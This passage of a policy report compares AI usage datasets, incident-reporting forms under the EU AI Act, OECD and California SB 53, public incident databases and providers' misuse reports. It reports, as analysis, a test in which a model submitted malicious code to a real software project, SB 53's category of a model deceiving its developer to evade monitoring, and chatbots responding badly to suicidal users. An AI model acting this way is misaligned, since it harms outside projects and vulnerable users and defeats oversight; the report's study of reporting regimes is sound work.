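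The sample leaves out business and education plans, people who declared an age under 18, users who opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages, and anyone not logged in. It also omits deleted conversations and banned accounts. These exclusions protect users who refused or withdrew their data, but they make the sample unsuitable for estimating misuse, and probably for studying the subjects people most want to keep private.

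### A recurring dataset

In February 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the study into a regular series called Signals, with quarterly updates. Signals includes a data dictionary that defines every column and file, which is the closest thing to a usage template in these reports. For instance, it defines "share_of_messages" as a weighted fraction between 0 and 1, and each file specifies the group the fraction refers to. The dictionary also reproduces the classifiers' prompts. The October release, *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), has a licence that lets anyone reuse the data with attribution. The format has definitions, an owner and version numbers, but only OpenAI uses it for reporting.

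In the first version, OpenAI classified 100,000 messages a month and protected the results with differential privacy. It added random noise to each count before calculating the shares, so that nobody could learn much about any one message from the published figures. OpenAI set the strength of this guarantee with two parameters, ε = 2 and δ = 1/N, where N is the number of messages that the users covered by the sample sent in the period. Roughly, adding or removing one message can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4, apart from a very small allowance set by δ.

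The amount of noise depends on how much one message can affect the whole release. A message can appear in at most 21 of the breakdowns, with a weight of no more than 1.5 in each:

Δ = √(21 × 1.5²) ≈ 6.87

If OpenAI doubled the number of breakdowns to 42, Δ would rise by about 41%, and OpenAI would have to add more noise to every count or accept a weaker privacy guarantee. The extra noise would hardly affect a worldwide total, but it could obscure the figure for a rare topic in a small US state. The same trade-off would apply to a template with many usage fields.

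### Donated conversations and other sources

Outsiders can also study conversations that users have chosen to share, such as those in WildChat, a public database of ChatGPT messages. Researchers can read the messages, invent their own categories and check one another's work, which they can't do with a table of percentages.

People who donate their conversations may not be typical users. Tamkin and colleagues compared Claude.ai with two public collections, WildChat and LMSYS-1M-Chat, and found that programming made up 15–25% of conversations across the datasets. The ChatGPT study put it at only 4.2% of messages, though the units, dates and classifiers differ. WildChat also contained many requests to write prompts for image generators, while people in the LMSYS collection often tested the model's abilities and limits.

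WildChat may be more useful for testing classifiers than for estimating how the public uses AI. Harvard (2025) reported that the ChatGPT researchers checked their classifiers against human judgements and tested them on WildChat. Several providers could do the same and publish the results. If one classifier labelled 40% of WildChat as work and another labelled 30%, readers would know that the classifiers caused some of the difference between the companies' reports.

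Some reports cover a single sector or subject. Anthropic published a study of scientific research in November 2026 that examined 207,049 sessions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*. OpenAI publishes separate Enterprise Signals that cover business customers by industry and business function. Chatterji and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Tomlinson and colleagues, who classified conversations with Microsoft's Copilot.

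### How much use is for work?

Both companies report on how much use is for work. The table compares the ChatGPT study, OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) and the June edition of the Economic Index.

| | Chatterji and colleagues | OpenAI, Signals | Anthropic, Economic Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main unit | Messages | Messages | Conversations, with tokens in some analyses |
| Period | May 2024 to mid-2025 | July 2024 to September 2026 | Spring 2026, with daily samples |
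| Population | Logged-in adults on consumer plans | Users of Free, Go, Plus and Pro accounts | Users of Claude's chat, Cowork and Claude Code, plus API customers |
| Purpose categories | Work or non-work | Work or non-work | Work, personal or coursework |
| Other categories | Topic, intent, work activity | Topic, intent, work activity | Output, occupational task, autonomy |
| Business customers | Not included | In a separate series | API figures, mostly from businesses, shown separately |
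| Geography | Country of account | Country and US state | Country and US state |

In June 2025, work accounted for 27% of messages on ChatGPT's consumer plans, down from 47% a year earlier. The share fell because personal use grew faster than work use, but work messages still more than tripled, from 213 million to 716 million a day. A report that gave only the percentages could lead readers to think people were using ChatGPT less for work. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) describes the balance between work and personal use in the first quarter of 2026 as in line with past trends.

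Claude's figures look very different. Around 65% of weekday conversations in chat and Cowork were for something other than personal use. But that 65% includes coursework, for which OpenAI has no category. OpenAI's classifier only labels whether a message seems related to work or employment, so homework would normally count as non-work.

A partial adjustment is to subtract all requests for tutoring or teaching, about 10% of all ChatGPT messages, from the 73% that were non-work. This leaves about 63%, which is still well above Claude's personal share, even at weekends. Personal matters therefore probably made up a larger share of consumer ChatGPT use in 2025 than of Claude use in 2026. The comparison is rough because students also ask for essays and summaries, one company counts messages and the other counts conversations, and the figures are about a year apart.

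Neither company's figures give the work share for all its products. Suppose that ChatGPT's business plans had carried 263 million messages a day in June 2025, a tenth of the consumer volume, and that all of them were for work:

(716 + 263) ÷ (2,627 + 263) ≈ 34%

Business customers would have had to send about 1.2 billion messages a day for work to make up half of all messages. Knowing the volume of business messages would greatly narrow the possible range for work's share. Calculating a combined share for the two companies would also require Anthropic's total volume in the same unit, because the larger service should count for more in the average.

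### Fields for a usage template

A usage template could borrow much of its content from these reports. The right-hand column lists what different providers would have to agree on.

| Field | Existing example | What to agree on |
|---|---|---|
| Products and exclusions | OpenAI's list of plans | Whether to include business plans, APIs and coding agents |
| Total volume | Daily message counts in the ChatGPT study | Which units every provider reports |
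| Purpose | Work, personal or coursework in the Economic Index | How to treat mixed conversations |
| Topic and task | Signals' topics and O*NET activities | A common list, with room for new uses |
| Output | The Economic Index's 30-plus types | Whether plain answers count as outputs |
| Delegation | Anthropic's autonomy scale from 1 to 5 | How to score long tasks with little human input |
| Location | Signals' countries and US states | Whether to give counts, shares or ranks |
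| Classifier | The prompts in OpenAI's data dictionary | A shared test set and a way to report errors |
| Privacy method | Signals' noise parameters and Clio's minimum cluster sizes | The smallest group a provider may report |

Total volume is probably the most valuable addition, since it would let readers turn shares into quantities and combine reports. The delegation field is less settled. OpenAI distinguishes asking from doing based on the user's request, while Anthropic's scale describes how much the AI decides for itself. For example, a request to translate a document counts as "doing" but leaves Claude little discretion. Anthropic also expects classification to become harder as AI systems interact more with one another.

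These fields would still leave out important uses. O*NET's activities include recruiting people and prescribing medical treatments, both high-risk uses of the kind regulators care about. But Signals gives O*NET figures only for the United States. It also combines rare activities under "Other" for privacy and reliability, so the published data can omit a use with serious consequences because it is rare.

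A larger or more targeted sample helps to some extent. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51% of US conversations on Claude.ai concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% were requests for advice on whom or what to vote for. In a sample of that size, 0.01% is at most 25 conversations, which is enough to show that such requests are rare but too few to compare states or age groups.

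Consumer chats are also a poor source of information on many high-risk systems. A tool that ranks job applicants for an employer, for example, would more likely run through an API or a business account. The Economic Index's API data excludes customers who reach Claude through another company's cloud, and it is not broken down by application. A template could include the number of customer applications in each high-risk sector and whether they make or support decisions about people. Pratt and Tanjaya suggest that deployers may be best placed to collect usage data, which model providers would then aggregate and share.

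The use of open models needs separate reporting arrangements. A cloud host could report the number of requests or tokens for each open model without examining anyone's text. These counts would not include copies run on private computers, for which Pratt and Tanjaya suggest surveys and identifiers, among other methods. In 2026 the Partnership on AI found that existing guidance on open-model reporting was hard to put into practice, and that this reduced reporting.

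### Privacy and commercial secrecy

Tamkin and colleagues identify four obstacles to analysing and sharing usage data. Conversations contain sensitive information, reading them can distress reviewers, there are far too many for people to read, and the results may help competitors. Automated classification largely addresses reviewers' distress and the volume of conversations, and aggregation greatly reduces the privacy risk.

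Some privacy objections remain. A minimum group size cannot guarantee that a written summary reveals no private information, which is why attacks like those in *CLIOPATRA* are worth studying. Signals has a formal guarantee, but it applies to single messages, is weaker for someone with several messages in the sample, and covers only what OpenAI publishes. People may reasonably object to a company's software analysing their conversations at all, but excluding those who opt out makes the data less representative. These objections justify limiting detail and testing the safeguards, but they are weak reasons to withhold a national total or the share of messages about cooking.

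Aggregation does much less to protect commercial secrets, because a total can be exactly what a competitor wants to know. OpenAI often publishes relative figures instead of totals. For the first quarter of 2026, it reported that the Dominican Republic had risen from 53rd to 44th in messages per person, without giving the number of messages. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) charts regional growth relative to July 2023, so a region that grew from one million users to five million looks the same as one that grew from 100 million to 500 million.

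Relative figures show where adoption is rising, but they can't be used to calculate how often something goes wrong. OpenAI has already published daily message totals for 2024 and 2025, and its *From asking to doing* (2026) put the number of ChatGPT users at more than one billion. The case for keeping worldwide totals secret is therefore weak. It is stronger for figures broken down by country, industry or customer, which a provider could publish after a delay or in broad bands, or give to a regulator in confidence.

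Outside researchers could also help to choose the questions. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three research groups designed their own studies of Claude. Anthropic collected the aggregate data, and the groups analysed it independently. This addresses one weakness of company reports, which is that the company often chooses the questions. But the researchers still depended on Anthropic to draw the sample and run the classifiers, so they could not fully check the figures they received.

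## Reports of serious incidents

After a serious incident involving an AI system, such as a death or the failure of a water supply, the company behind the system has a few days to report the incident to an authority, often in confidence. The company may still be investigating at the deadline, so its first report can be incomplete, and others follow. By contrast, companies choose when to publish usage reports and what period each one covers.

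By December 2026, standard forms were more developed for serious incidents than for any other post-deployment information. The European Commission had published one form and drafted another. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that develops common policy standards, had a reporting framework, and California law required reporting. However, these schemes covered different events.

### Incidents, hazards, near misses, flaws and vulnerabilities

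Suppose a hospital uses software that suggests drug doses, and the software sometimes misplaces a decimal point. This is a flaw, even if nobody has noticed it. If an attacker could cause the error deliberately by sending the software a specially prepared file, the flaw is also a vulnerability. A suggestion of ten times the right dose is a hazard, because it could hurt someone. The result is a near miss if a nurse spots the mistake in time, and an incident if the patient takes the dose and falls ill.

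Not everyone defines "AI incident" the same way. The OECD defines it as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) repeats this definition and notes that the OECD uses "AI hazard" for events that are only potentially harmful. But *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) also counts events that could have caused harm as incidents.

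The AI Act defines only a "serious incident". This is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Act does not define "incident". The Commission's draft guidance lists examples of incidents or malfunctions, including misclassifications, large drops in accuracy and temporary downtime, but a provider would have to report them only if they led to serious harm.

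*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) reviewed the main definitions of AI incidents and found that they differ mostly on whether they count unrealised harm. Most policy definitions require actual harm, while public databases tend to use broader definitions.

Vulnerabilities have separate rules. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* overview, manufacturers of products with digital elements have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026.

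### The EU template for general-purpose models

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track, document and report serious incidents without undue delay. Models with systemic risk are roughly the most capable ones with the widest reach. Providers must report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and to national authorities where appropriate.

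The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). It follows Commitment 9 of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that providers can use to show that they comply with the Act. A law firm's guide, act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, lists nine items that a provider must report to the best of its knowledge:

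1. the start and end dates of the incident, or the best approximations
2. the harm, and the victim or affected group
3. the chain of events that led to the incident
4. the model involved
5. the material available that shows the model's involvement
6. what the provider has done or intends to do in response
7. what it recommends that the authorities do
8. a root cause analysis, covering the model's outputs, the inputs and any failure of safeguards
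9. any related patterns from the provider's monitoring, such as data on near misses

The initial report covers the first seven items, and the provider notes anything it does not yet know. The provider has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Each period starts when the provider learns or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. The provider then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

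For example, a provider that learns on 1 March that its model may have contributed to a death has until 11 March to send the initial report. If it sends the report on 11 March, the first update is due by 8 April. If it resolves the incident on 20 April, the final report is due by 19 June.

The template has no field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, although the law firm act legal would have expected one. The Commission has made clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the firm thinks it is not yet clear whether this will hold in practice.

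Providers that follow the Code must also look for incidents. They review police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and they make it easier for users and companies that build on their models to report problems. This partly makes up for how little a provider can see once another company has put its model into a product.

The Act's definition of a serious incident does not include the Code's category of cybersecurity breaches. A provider following the Code could therefore report a breach that caused none of the harms listed in the Act. There is already some dispute about when providers must report. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) describes a report that the Act may not have required. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging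 Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was reportable but that future incidents may not be. In November 2026, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

The public may never see the reports. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that incident reports under the AI Act go to different authorities, and that nobody has a mandate to combine or publish them.

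### The draft form for high-risk systems

Article 73 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls a safety function in a regulated product. The provider reports serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, a national regulator, in the country where they occurred.

The European Commission put draft guidance and a draft form out for consultation in September 2025. According to its *Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commission's guidance on incident reporting*, the form is meant to standardise the process and harmonise the information that authorities receive.

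The form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has five sections. The administrative section includes the dates when the incident happened, when someone detected it, and when the provider realised it was reportable. The reporter marks the report as initial, follow-up or final, gives the expected date of the next report, and ticks a type of harm. The reporter can also list other authorities that already know about the incident, and the laws under which they received a report.

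The second section identifies the system by its EU database number, name, intended purpose, serial and batch numbers, and software and firmware versions. The third covers what went wrong, the effects, the likely cause, the number of users affected, who was operating the system and how they responded. In the fourth, the provider gives its preliminary findings, corrective actions and planned investigations, and later adds the root causes. The provider also states whether it has reviewed its risk assessment and whether that assessment is still adequate. If the event turns out not to be reportable, the provider explains why. The last section is for general comments.

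Some of this wording suits physical products better than software. The form refers to a "manufacturer" and has a field for a batch number, but none specifically for the general-purpose model that a company built its system on. The field for the number of users affected could also be misleading. If a recruitment tool wrongly rejects 3,000 applicants for one employer, the employer is the user, so the provider could truthfully report one affected user unless the instructions defined the term more broadly.

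The draft guidance covers how to decide whether an incident is serious enough to report. An incident counts as a cause if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. Indirect causes also count, such as an AI system misreading a scan and leading a doctor to choose the wrong treatment. However, the European Commission would exclude harm from unexpected user errors and limit the reporting duty to a system's intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse.

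Serious harm to health includes an injury that puts someone in hospital and a psychological illness that impairs daily life. Property damage should exceed 5% of the purchase price to count as serious, so a dent that costs €500 to repair on a €20,000 machine would not qualify. Breaches of fundamental rights count only if they interfere significantly with those rights on a large scale. A provider may need data from many customers to detect a breach on that scale.

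The reporting deadlines are two days for critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for most other cases. The two-day limit also applies to a serious incident that is a "widespread infringement", which harms people's collective interests in several EU countries. Before telling the authorities, the provider must not change the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. This could be difficult for software companies, which often respond to a dangerous fault by patching it immediately.

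The duty to report serious incidents does not apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, published on 24 July 2026, gave companies more time to comply with parts of the Act, as Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* explains. According to Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, an overview from Latvia's central bank, incident reporting will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The bank still lists the guidance on incident reporting as a draft, although MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025) reported that the Commission planned to develop guidelines on the subject during 2026.

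### The OECD framework and California's duty

The OECD's voluntary common reporting framework, published in 2025, has 29 criteria. The OECD intends it as a benchmark for different countries and industries. According to Sidhu and colleagues, it covers how people were using the system, how autonomous it was, and whether several systems interacted. Reporters state whether the system directly caused the harm or contributed to it, and can choose categories such as overreliance, intentional misuse and human error. They can also specify which groups the incident affected, such as children, businesses or trade unions.

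The Commission aims to align EU incident monitoring with the OECD's work where possible, but its draft form has no separate fields for autonomy or interacting systems. An authority comparing incidents across countries would have to extract this information from the written descriptions.

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) applies to developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models. It defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

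- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or removal, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

The fourth kind does not require any harm to have occurred, but it excludes behaviour in an evaluation designed to bring it out.

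Under California's SB 53, developers have 15 days to report a serious incident to the California Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law specifies only four items for the reporting channel: the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description in plain language, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Developers do not have to publish the reports, but from 2027 the Office must produce an annual summary of anonymised, aggregated information. New York's reporting duty, which begins in 2027, uses California's definition of a serious incident.

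An expert group convened at the governor's request had recommended a broader approach. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) supported adverse event reporting as a way to learn about harms that emerge as people adopt AI widely, and thought existing regulators could deal with many of the problems it revealed. SB 53's channel covers only a few extreme cases, so it will reveal little about everyday harms.

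### What the forms have in common

The first table compares the rules as they stood in December 2026.

| | EU, general-purpose models | EU, high-risk systems | OECD | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Serious harm, or a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code | Serious harm | Actual harm of a listed type | A critical safety incident |
| First deadline | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | 2, 10 or 15 days | None | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger |
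| Who files | Model provider | System provider | Depends on who adopts the framework | Frontier developer |
| Recipient | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | National market surveillance authority | Depends on who adopts the framework | Office of Emergency Services |
| Publication | Not required | Not required | Depends on who adopts the framework | Annual summary from 2027 |
| Status | Published, for current use | Draft, with the duty starting in December 2027 | Published, voluntary | In force |

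The second compares the main fields.

| Field | EU, general-purpose models | EU, high-risk systems | OECD | California | Shared by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Start and end | Start, end and detection | Timeline | Date | All four |
| Account of events | Chain of events | Description | Description | Short statement | All four |
| Harm or reason for reporting | Resulting harm | Tick-box categories | Harm types and severity | Why the event qualifies | All four |
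| System | Model involved | Product and version numbers | Use, autonomy and interacting systems | Whether use was internal | All four, in different forms |
| People affected | Victim or group | Number of users | Types of stakeholder | Not listed | Three |
| Cause | Root cause analysis | Likely cause, then root causes | Categories and explanation | Not listed | Three |

The shared fields might be enough to show that two reports concern the same event, but not to compare how often different causes led to harm. Even the dates may not match, because, as Sidhu and colleagues note, an incident's end date could mean the day someone fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. If a faulty credit-scoring tool is repaired in a week but customers wait six months for their loans, those dates are months apart.

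Sidhu and colleagues propose their own template, in which reporters mark each date or number as known, estimated or unknown, so that readers would not mistake a guess for a measurement. The end date is the day the system returned to normal functioning. Reporters can repeat the system fields for each system involved, and choose possible causes from a list that includes data, the model, user behaviour and gaps in governance. Later reports use the same incident number as the first.

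This template would fix several weaknesses in the Commission's forms, but the researchers present it as a starting point and report no trial of it. They also do not settle how to count repeated failures. If a fault in one model harms people through 40 products, that could count as one incident or 40.

### Flaws found by outsiders

These forms have no obvious place for an outside researcher to report a flaw that hasn't yet hurt anyone. The template from Sidhu and colleagues accepts reports from third parties, but the reporter must identify the affected parties, the nature of the impact and the type of harm. For a flaw, more useful details would be how to reproduce it, which versions have it, whether other companies' models share it, and when the researcher intends to publish.

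Many companies have their own channels for reporting problems. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the published safety frameworks of 11 AI developers. Eight explicitly included a bug bounty, which pays people for finding faults, and six explicitly included reporting channels. The review did not cover the companies' full internal practices. A researcher who finds the same flaw in four companies' models may have to report it to each company separately, in a different format each time.

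The EU Code protects some outside testers. Providers that sign it give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models and agree not to retaliate against them for testing within certain limits. Providers cannot delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days unless the circumstances are exceptional. The Code does not prescribe a form for these findings, and its protections do not cover everyone who discovers a flaw while using a product.

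Experts also want companies to share such information with each other. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 experts from industry, government and other fields ranked sharing threat information and incident reports as the second most important priority in AI security. A common form for reporting flaws would make sharing easier, but it would need rules on who may see a flaw before the provider has fixed it.

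### Public incident databases

Public databases rely mainly on news stories and volunteers, so they can record incidents that no company has reported. The AI Incident Database defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. The AIAAIC Repository covers events that become public and cause or could cause harm. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses the organization's own definitions and collects reports from the news media.

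The AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes. One, developed at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, separates tangible harm, such as an injury, from intangible harm. Another records the system's goal, its technology and the technical cause of the failure, marking each label as "known" or "potential". A scheme from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology records whether a human or an AI caused the event, whether it was intentional, and when it occurred. Sidhu and colleagues consider this variety useful because classifying a harm serves a different purpose from classifying its cause. But nobody has applied any of the schemes to the whole database, so a search by category will miss cases.

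The number of entries is also a poor measure of harm. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for US cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found 77 matching entries for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three individual cases remained, with four people harmed. In the AI Incident Database, the number of entries understated the harm instead. Its 12 matches for 2025 represented about 10,000 to 110,000 instances of harm, almost all from two entries about whole platforms.

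### A chatbot linked to a user's self-harm

The EU definition of a serious incident covers death and serious harm to health, and the Code specifies that this includes mental health. Suppose someone confides for months in a chatbot that uses a general-purpose model with systemic risk, and then harms themselves. The model's provider would have 10 days from learning of the model's involvement to report to the AI Office if the person died, or 15 days if the person survived with serious harm.

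Causation is the hardest part to establish. The person may have been ill long before using the chatbot, and nobody can know for certain what would have happened without it. The Code makes it easier to decide whether to report, since a provider must do so if it suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model led to the harm, and can leave the root cause analysis for later. But the provider may not know about the case until a family sues, especially if another company runs the chatbot.

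If the chatbot uses a smaller model without systemic risk, Article 55 does not apply. Article 73 will not normally require a report either, even after 2027, because general conversation and companionship are not among the high-risk uses it covers. If the chatbot is a medical device, the Article 73 duty covers only breaches of fundamental rights. The AI Act could therefore require a report to the AI Office when one person is harmed, but no report when another suffers the same harm after a similar conversation.

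A single injury would not normally qualify as a reportable incident in California, where the reporting duty covers catastrophic risks, stolen or altered models, loss of control and deception of the developer. Under the OECD's definition, the injury would be an incident if an AI system directly or indirectly led to it. The AI Incident Database could include it on the basis of an allegation alone.

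Most harmful conversations never lead to a lawsuit or a news story. Mengesha and colleagues estimated from public sources how many such conversations took place in the United States. They started with OpenAI's finding that around 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied this share to estimated US users of all the main chatbots, then used OpenAI's test results to estimate how often the chatbot responded badly.

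| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with an undesirable response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with an undesirable response | 60% | 33% |

The number of bad chatbot responses rose by about two-thirds, while their rate fell by almost half. Mengesha and colleagues classify such trends into four groups, based on how many people are exposed and the rate of harm. In an "escalating" trend, both are rising, and in a "receding" trend, neither is. In a "mitigating" trend, exposure rises but the rate of harm does not. In a "concentrating" trend, exposure falls but the rate of harm does not. They rated the chatbot trend as mitigating, with a probability of 58.6%. They gave a 31.6% probability that the data could not support any classification, and 9.8% that the trend was escalating.

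These rough estimates assume that other companies' chatbots and users resemble OpenAI's, and they treat a conversation with a teenager the same as one with an adult. They also count bad responses, which are much more common than injuries. Still, regulators who saw only the rising number of bad responses could conclude that chatbots were becoming more dangerous per conversation, when they were probably becoming less so.

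### Malicious code in a safety test

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute ran a test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. The Institute reported that no harm resulted.

The EU's rules for general-purpose models do not exempt this event just because it happened during a test. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 115 Mandatory reporting of risk events* reproduces a passage of the AI Act that applies the reporting duty when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". But without any of the harms listed in the Act's definition, the event is not a serious incident.

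The Code could lead to a different answer, since its category of serious cybersecurity breaches includes cyberattacks. One could argue that submitting malicious code to a real project is an attack, but also that an attempt that did no damage is not a serious breach. If the incident counted as a serious breach, Anthropic would have to report it within five days of learning that its model was involved. The Institute would not have to report it because it did not provide the model. If a tester took a month to inform a provider, the five days would start only after that month.

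If the event does not count as a breach, it is probably a near miss. The Code does not require a separate report for a near miss, but if it seriously undermines the provider's case that the risks are acceptable, the provider must update its Model Report within a reasonable time. The Model Report is the main document on a model's risks that the provider gives to the AI Office.

California's definition probably does not cover the event either. Nobody died or was injured, and the clause on deception concerns a model that deceives its own developer, whereas this malicious code went to an outside project. The event would be a hazard under the OECD's definitions. The AI Incident Database could record it as a near harm, and the AIAAIC Repository includes events that could have caused harm. A volunteer could therefore create a public record of the event, even though no company had a clear duty to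 report it.

### Do recorded incidents show signs of official reporting?

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) looked for signs that companies had taken the steps that regulations and frameworks call for. It started with 1,365 records from the AI Incident Database. Limiting these to incidents from 2020 to 2026 and removing cases such as scams, misinformation and copyright disputes left 480.

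Researchers compared incident records with provisions from the AI Act, the EU's data protection law (GDPR) and NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. Software searched the records for keywords, such as terms for notifying an authority or withdrawing a system. It then classified each incident under each applicable provision as compliant, partially compliant, non-compliant or lacking enough evidence.

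The researchers found no evidence of a formal report for 82.9% of the incidents to which they applied Article 73 of the AI Act. For 77.1% of all incidents, they found no evidence of the monitoring that the Act requires of providers after sale. Companies had recalled, suspended or removed the system in 57.5% of cases, but mostly in reaction to harm. The researchers lacked enough evidence to judge 92.2% of the 219 incidents to which they applied GDPR.

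The 82.9% figure mainly shows how rarely public accounts mention official reporting. These figures do not show that companies broke the law, because Article 73 did not yet apply to any of the incidents, and many happened before the AI Act existed. Companies may also have filed reports in confidence, in which case journalists would not have known to mention them and the software would have found no keywords.

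Mumtaz and colleagues also compared incidents that companies detected through their own monitoring with those that outsiders discovered. They rated 87.5% of the 24 internally detected incidents as at least partly compliant with the AI Act's monitoring provision, but only 5.3% of the other 456. They acknowledge that the internal group is small, that companies with good monitoring may be better run in general, and that many incidents detected internally never become public.

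This comparison is also flawed because the researchers used how an incident came to light as part of their evidence of monitoring. A company that found the problem itself was therefore already more likely to receive a good rating, so the result is weak evidence about whether monitoring leads companies to report incidents.

A more direct test would compare the incidents in public databases with the reports that authorities receive. Researchers could then estimate how many known incidents companies had failed to report, and how many reported incidents had never reached the press. Authorities would have to release at least the number of reports they received, by date and type of harm, or let researchers match the records in confidence, but they would not have to publish the reports.

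## Figures on misuse, user feedback, environmental cost and jobs

Most of what goes wrong with AI systems never meets the threshold for a serious incident report. Providers disclose everyday misuse, complaints, energy use and effects on work, if at all, through periodic figures or accounts of selected cases. The Partnership on AI reviewed 13 providers in 2026, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI (Smith, 2026, *Report on foundation model impacts released*). It found that the public knows more than ever about usage and possible effects on the labour market, but still doesn't know how common harms are.

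### Misuse as case studies

In a threat report, a provider describes people it caught misusing its models and what it did about them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs). One case is a Russian espionage operation that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its operators used AI agents to check whether security products had detected their malware and to rebuild it if they had. Anthropic gives each cyber case a code and explains what the attackers used AI for.

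OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) uses headings such as actor, behaviour and impact to describe two groups of ChatGPT accounts, both probably from China. OpenAI rated their impact in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an influence operation spreads, because the activity stayed on one platform and attracted little attention.

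Google's reports draw on a wider range of evidence. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) combines information from Gemini, Google's AI model, with the group's own research and investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident response business. A later edition, listed on Google Cloud's *Threat Intelligence* page, covers misuse of both Gemini and other companies' tools. A case in Google's reports may therefore not involve a Google model.

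Counting the cases would not show which company has the most misuse. Anthropic says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. The number of cases also depends on how many investigators a company has and what tips they receive. For example, OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation in Cambodia that began with a lead from WhatsApp. Attackers may use different AI models at different stages of an operation, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026). Each provider may therefore see only part of an operation, and two providers could report the same one.

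Misuse cases would be easier to compare if providers classified them with the same codes. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse over one year. They matched each account's activity to ATT&CK, a catalogue of attack techniques maintained by MITRE, a US nonprofit. About 69% of the actors used Claude to develop capabilities such as malware, while 6.5% used it to move through a network they had already entered. MITRE numbers each version of its catalogue, so other providers could code their cases using the same version.

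Guru and colleagues also gave each actor a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding scores for the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution and the impact. Traditional formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so someone who built working malware but had no known victim would score zero. The share of actors rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.

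This increase may not reflect misuse of Claude as a whole. The researchers selected accounts with enough detail to code, and they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. ATT&CK also has no codes yet for an AI agent that carries out several stages of an attack on its own. The actor with the maximum risk score of 100 used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk actors did. A template for threat cases would therefore need fixed codes and space to describe new behaviour.

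### Banned accounts

Anthropic (2026) publishes counts of banned accounts every six months on its Transparency Hub. The table combines these with figures from the editions of February 2025, August 2025 and January 2026. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

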